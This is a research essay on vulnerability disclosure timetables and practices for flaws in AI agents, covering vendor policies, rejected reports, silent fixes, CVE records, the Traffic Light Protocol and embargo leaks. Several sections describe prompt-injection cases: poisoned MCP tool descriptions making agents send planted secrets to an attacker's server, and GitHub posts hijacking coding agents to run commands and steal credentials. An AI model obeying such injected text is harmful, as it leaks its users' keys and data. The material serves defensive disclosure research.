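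Earlier attacks are probably more harmful even if their number stays the same, because fewer operators have a patch by then. The alerts don't show how much more harm they do, and flaws that people publish at once may differ from those they report quietly. The two lines of research support setting a deadline over publishing immediately or never publishing, since publication makes both vendors and attackers act faster.

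All of these studies predate AI-written exploits. AI lets attackers start sooner after publication and lets less skilled people take part, so immediate disclosure may now do more harm than Mitra and Ransbotham measured. But secrecy may also protect less than it did. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) discusses two flaws in the web language PHP that researchers found with AI help. Amazon's cloud division saw exploitation attempts before the public disclosure, though it was unsure whether any had worked on real systems. Syed and Khan stress that this is not evidence that the attackers used AI.

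Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported more flaws. Perhaps this is because attackers choose moments when security staff are busy. The finding looks more important now than in 2015, because AI has made periods of heavy reporting much more common.

### Current timetables

CERT/CC has used its 45-day rule since announcing it on a public mailing list in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). It can publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

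Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If a fix reaches users in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. In July 2025 it began a trial of also announcing the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of a report, without technical details. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero explained that the aim is to alert companies that build on someone else's component, because a supplier's fix is often available before they include it in their own products. Agents similarly depend on connectors and frameworks from other suppliers.

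Willis said flatly that this would not help attackers. That is reasonable for a phone's operating system, where knowing the product's name barely narrows the search. But a small connector may have only a few thousand lines of code, and an attacker with a capable model could search all of it after reading such a notice.

On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 of the year's reports as closed. The median time to close was 42 days, and only 19 reports closed within 30 days. Open-source projects were again among the quickest. FreeType, which draws fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days, and Linux kernel developers took between 7 and 31 days. Samsung took 36 to 94 days.

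Another six reports had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Ian McKellar, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), had argued that Google benefits when Project Zero finds flaws in competitors' products, so the team's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard. The list shows at least that the team publishes Google's delays too.

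These times will soon matter more because Project Zero is shortening its deadline. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported that it will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. At this year's pace, two thirds of the closed reports would have missed a 30-day deadline. Vendors will probably speed up when the deadline shortens, as they do in the model, but Project Zero is counting on them to speed up a lot.

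Anthropic announced a faster change on the same day, 16 November, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software and that are reported from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. According to the Chinese news report *AI找漏洞太快* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic said that the old deadline assumed flaws could stay private for a long time, and that AI may also help write fixes. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, a higher chance of rediscovery and faster fixes both shorten the best deadline.

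OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) presents coordinated disclosure as a practice that more capable AI will make necessary. OpenAI sets no deadline, and under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It can publish without consent in several circumstances, such as when a vulnerability is being actively exploited or the vendor fails to act with appropriate diligence. This flexibility suits maintainers who are doing their best, but it puts less pressure on vendors that want to delay.

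| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Full details after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably earlier | No set wait |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | 7 days | 30 days later |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 days | 45 days later; 30 from January 2027 |
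| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | Usually with the vendor's consent |

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask to extend the deadline by 14 days. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

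The harder problem is volume. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. It sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, so some may be mistaken, and many reports were too recent to expect a patch. But Project Zero's claim that publishing unfixed flaws does little harm depends on there being few of them. Project Zero had published 95 up to July 2025, while Anthropic could publish thousands if it enforced its deadlines strictly.

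Anthropic has not enforced its 90-day deadline strictly so far. In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for overdue serious flaws and promised to begin publishing unfixed ones in January 2027. This leniency protects users of projects that can't keep up, but a deadline speeds up vendors only if they believe it will be enforced. Volunteer maintainers who lack time may not respond to a deadline at all.

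Anthropic also publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, one for each finding. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Nobody can reconstruct the text from it, but once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can check that it matches its hash. Unlike Project Zero's early notices, the ledger doesn't give attackers any hint of what to search for, but operators can't act on it either.

### Flaws that no patch will remove

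Every deadline in these policies depends on a fix being possible. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that prompt injection can't be fixed. He wrote that blocking one malicious text does little because somebody finds another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw fixed misleads users about the risk. He attributed that risk to a design choice, since an attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do, and argued that users deserve to see what they have accepted.

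Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Security companies share news of a new virus publicly and quickly so that everyone can defend against it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He keeps private reporting for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

Arora, Telang and Xu's model supports his view on individual prompts. If a vendor can't write a patch however much it spends, a deadline won't make it write one sooner, and anyone who waits for a patch before publishing will never publish. A 90-day embargo is useful only if the vendor can do something in that time.

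A vendor can often fix the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak after Aim reported it privately. Bargury's exception for architecture would cover that case. Zenity itself reports vulnerabilities privately and allows 90 days before publishing, but reserves the right to publish earlier if a fix comes out. A finder therefore has to ask whether the vendor can block any step of the attack, such as the way data gets out. If so, the ordinary timetable makes sense for that step.

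Bargury is right that private reporting achieves little when no step in an attack can be blocked, but that doesn't mean finders should publish the working text. His own comparison with malware suggests the opposite, since he says defenders publish a malware file's hash, which identifies the file without letting a reader rebuild it. A hash works poorly against prompt injection because changing one word defeats it. The nearest equivalent is a description of the attack class, the products it affects and what a hijacked agent does, perhaps with a detection rule for that behaviour.

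Operators can act on that account by removing an agent's access to sensitive data or requiring approval before it sends anything out. The attack's exact wording adds little for them but could help an unskilled attacker, especially if it works on several products, as one template in Gray Swan's competition did.

Bargury would reply that people ignore abstract warnings. He wants organisations to see "visceral examples" of what can go wrong, and Schneier's memory of companies dismissing flaws as theoretical supports him. A recorded demonstration can show an agent leaking a file without revealing the text that caused the leak. Outsiders then have to trust the finder, who may be selling protection, as both Aim and Zenity do. The finder can reduce that problem by giving the full text to the vendor and an independent tester, but must then rely on them not to leak it.

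Existing rules for unfixable flaws don't fit prompt injection well. When a vendor declines to patch, Project Zero publishes the technical details at once and treats the report as an ordinary bug. This discourages vendors from dismissing real flaws, but a vendor may be right that prompt injection can't be patched, and the attack is still dangerous. CERT/CC allows more time for hard changes but still assumes they will eventually come. Anthropic's provision for flaws that affect many projects fits better, because the company aims to notify and support every maintainer before publication. But with prompt injection, as with EchoLeak, nobody has a full list of those affected.

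Syed and Khan more usefully suggest treating a private report, a restricted warning and a public advisory as separate decisions, each with its own evidence and audience. They tested their system only on scenarios they had constructed, so it isn't proven in practice, but separating the decisions needs no special software. A finder can publish the class and effect of an injection once the vendor has had a fair chance to block any step of the attack it can, while withholding the working text. The case for withholding that text ends when attackers are already using it widely or the models it works on are no longer in use.

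## How AI companies handle reports of agent flaws

A finder who reports a flaw privately depends on the vendor to receive the report, decide whether the problem counts as a vulnerability, reproduce it, fix it, and publish an advisory and a CVE. Reports about agents can fail at any of these steps.

### Intake and scope

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors accept reports. They took the vendors' names from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched for each vendor's policy on its website, through search engines and on bug bounty platforms, where companies offer payment for reports of valid flaws.

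The study found no public reporting channel for 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address or something similar. About 40% of vendors paid bounties, and 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 8% of the companies that make models had no channel, the lowest share of any group. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how many policies accept or exclude some of the problems they name.

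| Problem | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (a user getting a model to break its rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Of the 264 vendors sampled, only 14 had policies that named prompt injection, and 10 of those accepted reports of it. Policies were far more likely to accept problems described by their effect, such as one customer reading another's data. A finder is therefore better off reporting "an outsider can read a customer's files" than "prompt injection", even when both describe the same flaw.

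The vendors most often excluded AI problems because the problems had no demonstrable security impact or because the model was behaving as expected. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. This is a fair way to distinguish them from prompt injections, which harm someone other than the person who wrote them. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's security are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

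The study covers written policies up to August 2025, and companies can do more than their policies say. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

### Five rejected reports

Companies rule some agent flaws out of scope because each thinks another should deal with them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, tested attacks in which a malicious MCP server hides instructions, usually in the descriptions an agent reads to learn what the server's tools do.

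Researchers connected agents to an ordinary server and a malicious one, planted a secret file, and ran their own server to check whether the secret reached it. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, one of which was a plain connection to OpenAI's service for comparison. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. In most of the 2,113 successes, the agent made the call the attacker wanted. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 255 of them.

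Success rates depended much more on the model than on the framework. They ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejecting it |
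|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Passes on a server's information without validating it | The library is meant to pass it on exactly as given |
| LangChain | Skips checks on the input to tools | It works as intended |
| Maintainers of MCP's software kit | A server can change a tool after the user has approved it | The program running the agent should review tool calls |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server can change the definition of a tool's input | The attacker must already control the server, which the documentation calls trusted |
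| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned tool descriptions | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

Each reply is reasonable by itself. Someone who installs a malicious program can't usually blame the operating system, and deepset promised to make its documentation clearer. But together the replies leave the model as the main defence. OpenAI's policy treats model weaknesses as something a bounty programme can't fix, so an operator who chose a weak model would have no vendor to turn to.

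Shaikh and Montaruli call this a "structural accountability vacuum", although their own results give the frameworks some support. Their scanner for tool descriptions stopped only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They also propose that frameworks store a fingerprint of each description and alert the user if it changes. That directly addresses the complaint about MCP's software kit, but they haven't tested it. Five reports from one team are too few to show how vendors usually respond.

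A vendor that rejects a report loses most of its influence over what the finder publishes. Shaikh and Montaruli released their testing tool with all 45 scenarios. Most of these build on published techniques, so the release probably taught attackers little, but the four organisations gave operators no fix or advisory to accompany it.

### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025, security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks proposed changes to software projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and the agent reads what they write. Guan showed that an outsider could use prompt injection to make the agent run commands. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal passwords and keys, and Guan demonstrated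 that it could.

Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of ten and paid the person who reported it $100 in November. It blocked one command used in the attack and added a warning to its documentation, which advises using the agent only on changes from trusted people. According to Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Anthropic's position was that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

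Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested the same class of attack on other agents. Google accepted a report about its Gemini CLI Action and paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report on its Copilot agent, saying it knew about the problem and couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's code that the company had built protections against this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

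All three companies had accepted that the attack worked, but when Guan published in April 2026, none had issued an advisory or a CVE. None answered Lyons's questions. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that without a CVE, scanners can't flag a flaw and security teams have nothing to track.

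The repairs were also partial. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. He said the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with only a change of text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix. He thinks the vendors should give each agent only the tools it needs, instead of blocking commands one at a time.

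GitHub's first reply also shows why reproduction is harder with agents. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, the overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, but about one in fifteen combinations gave a different result. A vendor that tries a reported attack once may see it fail and wrongly close the report. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues cited lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI problems.

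### After April 2026

Anthropic does publish advisories for Claude Code, its coding agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) records one from April for a flaw that let the agent write files outside its permitted folder. That spring, though, Guan reported another flaw, in the sandbox that limits which internet addresses the agent can contact. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, an attacker could have combined it with a prompt injection to send private data out.

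Anthropic says it found and fixed the flaw before receiving Guan's report, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. The fix appeared in public code on 27 March and in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, without a CVE or a mention in the release notes. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan's complaint that this was the second such fix in five months without a CVE or advisory specific to Claude Code. The earlier sandbox flaw does have a CVE number, so the complaint about that one is only that Claude Code users got no notice of their own.

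At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Novee Security presented new attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A single malicious GitHub post could be enough to take over an agent. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE. A Korean news report, *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026), says Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. These accounts can both be true, since Anthropic had answered Guan's first report with a mitigation and a statement that the agent wasn't built to resist such attacks.

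The August CVE is a real change because it covers a prompt injection in a coding agent. But it concerns Novee's findings and doesn't help users of the agents in Guan's April post. Anthropic has also appointed a head of vulnerability disclosure.

Smaller vendors may be slower still. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security company Alt Security said in November it had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Vendors had fixed the five it had made public but had not yet fixed many of those it had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or Alt Security may have waited for them before publishing the flaws.

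### Why CVE records fit agent flaws poorly

A CVE record works best when a flaw affects one product and is fixed in a particular version, because scanners check version numbers. But whether a prompt injection succeeds depends on the model, the owner's instructions, the tools and the agent's permissions, and most of these can differ between two companies running the same version.

The model may not have a stable version either. Eight of the 18 models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had names without a date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model. A record that called a product vulnerable in July might be wrong by September even if no one installed anything.

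Flaws shared by several products are also hard to count. Guan's attack followed one pattern in three companies' products, and the weakness Shaikh and Montaruli reported exists in every framework they tested. The CVE system could treat each product separately, but a vendor usually decides whether its own product has a vulnerability. If it considers the behaviour intended, it has no reason to issue a CVE, and the finder has to persuade someone else to do it.

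Operators may also believe they are safe if a CVE record lists a fixed version when the vendor has blocked only one wording of an attack. Bargury objects to calling prompt injections fixed for this reason. But a record doesn't have to list a fix. A record for Anthropic's review agent could have marked every version as affected and repeated the advice in the documentation. It would have reached operators who had installed the agent months earlier and had no reason to read the documentation again.

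In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency behind the US National Vulnerability Database, asked for ideas on modernising it. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system, because AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. Their concern is mainly speed, but a faster database would still need a way to describe a flaw that depends on how each operator has set up an agent.

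### Who a silent fix harms

A silent fix is a repair made without an advisory or a CVE. It does little harm to users who install updates automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), about another Claude Code flaw, says that these users had already received the fix and advises everyone else to update. People who update by hand needed a similar notice about the sandbox flaw but got none. They may include some careful operators, since companies often delay new versions to test them.

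A silent fix also harms anyone who was already attacked. Fixing an agent doesn't cancel the keys it has leaked, so the owner has to replace them, and nobody will do that without knowing a theft was possible. In the attacks Guan described, the attacker could also remove the visible traces afterwards. This is true even of hosted services, where customers don't have to install the fix.

Without an advisory, other vendors miss a warning too. Microsoft researchers found that another of Anthropic's agents for GitHub could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content. Guan expected the same pattern in agents that handle email or chat messages. Vendors of such agents could have learned of the problem from an advisory in November 2025, but had to wait for his post in April.

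Attackers may not need an advisory, because they can work out a flaw from its patch. Anthropic's sandbox fix was in public code four days before the release that included it. Fixing open-source software without an advisory therefore mostly keeps the information from defenders.

When Guan published the details of the attacks, users had no official guidance on what to do. An advisory listing only the affected product, the effect and the mitigation would have given attackers much less information than his post did. The best argument for silence is that an advisory about a partial fix shows attackers which products are still vulnerable. That argument had some merit while only Guan and the vendors knew about the attacks, but the vendors couldn't stop him from publishing.

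A vendor can defensibly stay silent about a flaw if it runs the service itself, fixes the flaw for everyone at once, and has logs that show nobody exploited it. Customers then have nothing to install or investigate. A short delay in disclosure can also be defensible if automatic updates will reach most users within days and an advisory follows. Vendors can't reasonably publish a notice for every malicious wording they block, because operators would soon ignore the notices. One standing advisory for the product, updated when the risk changes, would be more useful.

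Whether a vendor publishes an advisory shouldn't depend on who found the flaw. Anthropic says it found the sandbox flaw itself. A company that finds hundreds of minor bugs in its own code can't write an advisory for each, but a user on an old version faces the same danger whoever found the flaw. None of the three agents in Guan's April post met the conditions for not publishing an advisory. GitHub's Copilot agent came closest because it runs on GitHub's own servers, but GitHub had not fixed the flaw.

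### One report for every vendor

Guan had to find the right reporting channel at three companies, and many finders never find it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a given flaw. The forms ranged from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US non-profit. Only three of the systems let the finder stay anonymous.

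Most forms asked only for the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need its version and how the finder accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Without such details, a real flaw can be impossible to reproduce.

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source form meant to solve these problems. Finders answer a few questions to classify the flaw, and the form then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are required. It produces a standard, machine-readable report. Finders can download the report and contact vendors on their own, or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC helped develop the form.

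Longpre and others had proposed much of this in 2025. In their plan, as summarised in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), a coordination centre would tag each report and vendors would subscribe to the relevant tags. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. For this to work with agents, vendors need to know which models and components their products contain, and finders often can't tell from outside. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies building on someone else's model should either name it or forward reports to its maker.

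Longpre and colleagues tested the form with researchers who used it to report flaws they had already found. The test showed whether people can fill in the form, but not whether it leads vendors to repair flaws sooner. A better form helps most when a company is receiving and reproducing a report. It wouldn't have changed the answers Shaikh and Montaruli received, because their reports reached the right people, who declined them. Sending one report to all four organisations and a coordinator might have helped a little, since someone would then have seen each company pointing to another. But it also gives more people the details of an unrepaired flaw, which any of them could leak.

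### Protection for finders

A finder also needs to know that reporting is legally safe. Testing an agent can mean making it break its rules or open files it shouldn't, and a company could treat that as an attack. Safe harbour is a company's legal promise not to punish or sue people for reporting in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. By those figures, roughly one in five of the 264 vendors offers safe harbour.

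Even a policy that welcomes AI reports can leave a finder unsure which tests are allowed. Piao and colleagues quote one that strictly prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which might include a successful prompt injection test. Most policies that don't mention AI also contain little about the law, and only 9% of them name a specific law.

The 2025 proposal includes wording that vendors can adopt. In return, finders would agree not to harm real users, to protect private data, and to test only systems the vendor has opened to them. Finders could meet those terms in most of the tests described here, for example by attacking their own accounts and planting false secrets, as Shaikh and Montaruli did.

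The last condition is the hardest to meet for agents, because a single test may involve a model from one company, a connector from another and an outside website. A promise from the agent's vendor doesn't bind the other two. It doesn't bind prosecutors either, which matters most for material such as child abuse images, where possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had guidance for finders on such material.

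## Restricted distribution: labels, embargoes and leaks

A vendor that has accepted a report often has to tell some people before it tells everyone. Other companies may need to repair the same component, and security firms may need time to write detection rules. Each recipient has to know who they may share the information with. ISACs and national cyber agencies, among others, regularly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for this purpose.

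### The five TLP labels

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. It released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *System for classifying sensitive information*. The definitions below follow that entry and *Traffic Light Protocol*, which reproduces FIRST's wording.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
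| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients or, in a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If a sender uses GREEN without defining the community, the community is everyone who works in cybersecurity or defence. That group is so large that a GREEN notice shouldn't contain anything the sender would mind an attacker reading.

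Suppose a finder reports a flaw in a connector that agents use to read and send email. The connector is invented, and the notices describe the flaw only by its effect.

| Label and audience | Notice |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED, to two engineers at the vendor | A stranger's email can make an agent send files to an outside address. Versions up to 3.2 have the flaw. The attached file contains the faulty code and a working example. Please tell us by 4 May whether your fix stops it. Do not forward this message. |
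| TLP:AMBER, to companies that run the connector | A stranger's email can make an agent send out files. Versions up to 3.2 have the flaw, and we expect a fix on 18 May. Until then, remove the agent's permission to send email. Check the outgoing mail log for messages that no employee requested. You may tell clients who use the connector. |
| TLP:CLEAR, to the public | Version 3.3 fixes a flaw that let a stranger's email make an agent send out files. Install it now. If you ran an earlier version, check the outgoing mail log and replace any passwords the agent could read. |

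The working example goes only to the engineers, who need it to test their fix. The AMBER notice contains a hint about where the flaw is, but operators need that hint to protect themselves. If the sender had chosen AMBER+STRICT, a company that runs agents for its clients could have switched off the email tool but couldn't have told the clients why.

TLP is only a convention, so no technical barrier stops a recipient from forwarding a RED message, and the protocol has no penalties of its own. The older version 1.0, published in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, requires senders to make sure recipients understand the labels, and recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing more widely.

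A sender who discovers a breach can stop sharing with the person responsible, but can usually take legal action only if that person signed a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement. Both require knowing who leaked. Protecting everyone else is more urgent. Once details are spreading, staying silent mostly keeps them from defenders, so the sender often has to publish early.

### Embargoes and early-access programmes

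An embargo restricts sharing until a set date. Open-source projects often use private mailing lists to warn distributors, the groups that package software for users. The lists associated with oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, allow embargoes of at most 14 days, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026).

Microsoft gives security companies technical details of coming fixes through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which it founded in 2008, so that their products can detect attacks when the patch appears. Some companies have also received proof-of-concept code for this purpose. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the programme has about 100 partners. Partners sign non-disclosure agreements, and according to Windows Central their contract also prohibits taking part in offensive attacks.

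Reports differ on how long before a patch partners receive notice. Cyber Security News, citing Bloomberg, gives 24 hours for most and up to five days for some trusted partners. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, gives about two weeks. The notices for one 2025 flaw went out 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the patch, so each figure may be right for some partners.

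A vendor usually shares details under embargo first with the companies that can protect the most users. It may also have to include anyone who finds the flaw independently, since someone who hasn't agreed to the embargo is free to publish.

Some agent vulnerabilities can be fixed without giving a list of companies advance notice. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak by itself, so telling a hundred other companies would have added risk without speeding up the repair. An embargo is more useful for a flaw in a popular connector, but nobody may know which companies have built the connector into their products. An embargo is also of little use if the recipients won't act. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported poisoned tool descriptions, all four organisations they contacted declined to treat them as flaws, so there was no fix to wait for before publishing.

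### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others. Each one keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
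| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not at 69 recipients. These probabilities are illustrative, but even a careful group becomes risky when it is large.

Each additional recipient adds less risk of a leak than the one before. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the first adds one percentage point and the hundredth adds about 0.4. Cutting a list from 100 to 90 therefore lowers the chance of a leak only from 63% to 60%. A vendor can protect exploit details much better by giving them to five people and sending the other 95 a notice that would do little damage if it leaked.

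Real recipients aren't equally careful. If 19 of them each have a 1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 34%, almost twice what it would be if all 20 were at 1%. The risk also grows with time. If 1% is the chance per week, 20 recipients who hold a secret for five weeks are as risky as 100 who hold it for one.

Leaks by different recipients are not independent either. Suppose 100 companies discuss a flaw in the same chat service, and the only danger is a 1% chance that someone breaks into it. The chance of a leak is then 1%, not the 63% it would be if each company had its own independent 1% risk, but a break-in exposes everything the companies wrote there. One leak can also cause others, because a recipient who sees rumours online may decide that the embargo is over. This leaves the vendor less time to respond to a first leak, though it doesn't make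 a first leak more likely.

### Microsoft and the SharePoint attacks

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It cites Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security company behind the contest.

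Microsoft found that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July, a day before it released a patch. The hackers then got around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one, ProPublica reported. Eye Security, which first identified the attacks, confirmed more than 400 compromised systems.

The dates, the attacks and the failure of the first patch are well established. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of the flaw, but none of these reports names such a partner or cites direct evidence of a leak.

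The timing suggests a leak, but only weakly. Partners received notices throughout the two weeks before the patch, so any attack in that period would have followed at least one notice. The attackers could also have found the flaw themselves, perhaps after hearing in May that SharePoint had one.

The programme's history made a leak plausible. In 2012, Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech for leaking proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw. Microsoft also removed Qihoo 360, which reports often mention alongside DPtech, but it did so after the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, not over a leak.

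In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. About a dozen Chinese companies were in the partner programme. Partners in these countries now get a general written description when the patch comes out, which is close to what the public gets, so in practice they have lost their early access.

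The new rule makes sense even if nobody leaked the SharePoint flaw, because a company that must report flaws to its government can't promise to keep them secret, however honest its staff are. Microsoft could judge that risk from the law alone, without proving misconduct.

But restricting these companies' access can also leave their customers in China less protected. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told The Wire China (2025) that Microsoft was weighing those users' protection against the possible use of the information in attacks. Adam Kozy, founder of the consultancy SinaCyber, still favoured having Chinese partners because the United States learns from them what China can do. He also thought there had been little oversight of which partners behaved responsibly.

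### PHP2Shell: the leak

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws were not in AI agents, but researchers found them with AI and nearly 100 companies were under the embargo, so the case is a good test of whether a large group can still keep such a secret.

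Most of the timeline comes from the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) summarise its statement. The entries for 16 and 17 October about Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, come from its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as reported in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Times are in UTC.

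| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices one of the flaws, but the security team can't agree on a fix |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif, a security company, reports both flaws |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds a matching flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an exploitation attempt |
| 19 October | Rumours start to spread |
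| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers appear online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes its fixes, a day earlier than planned |

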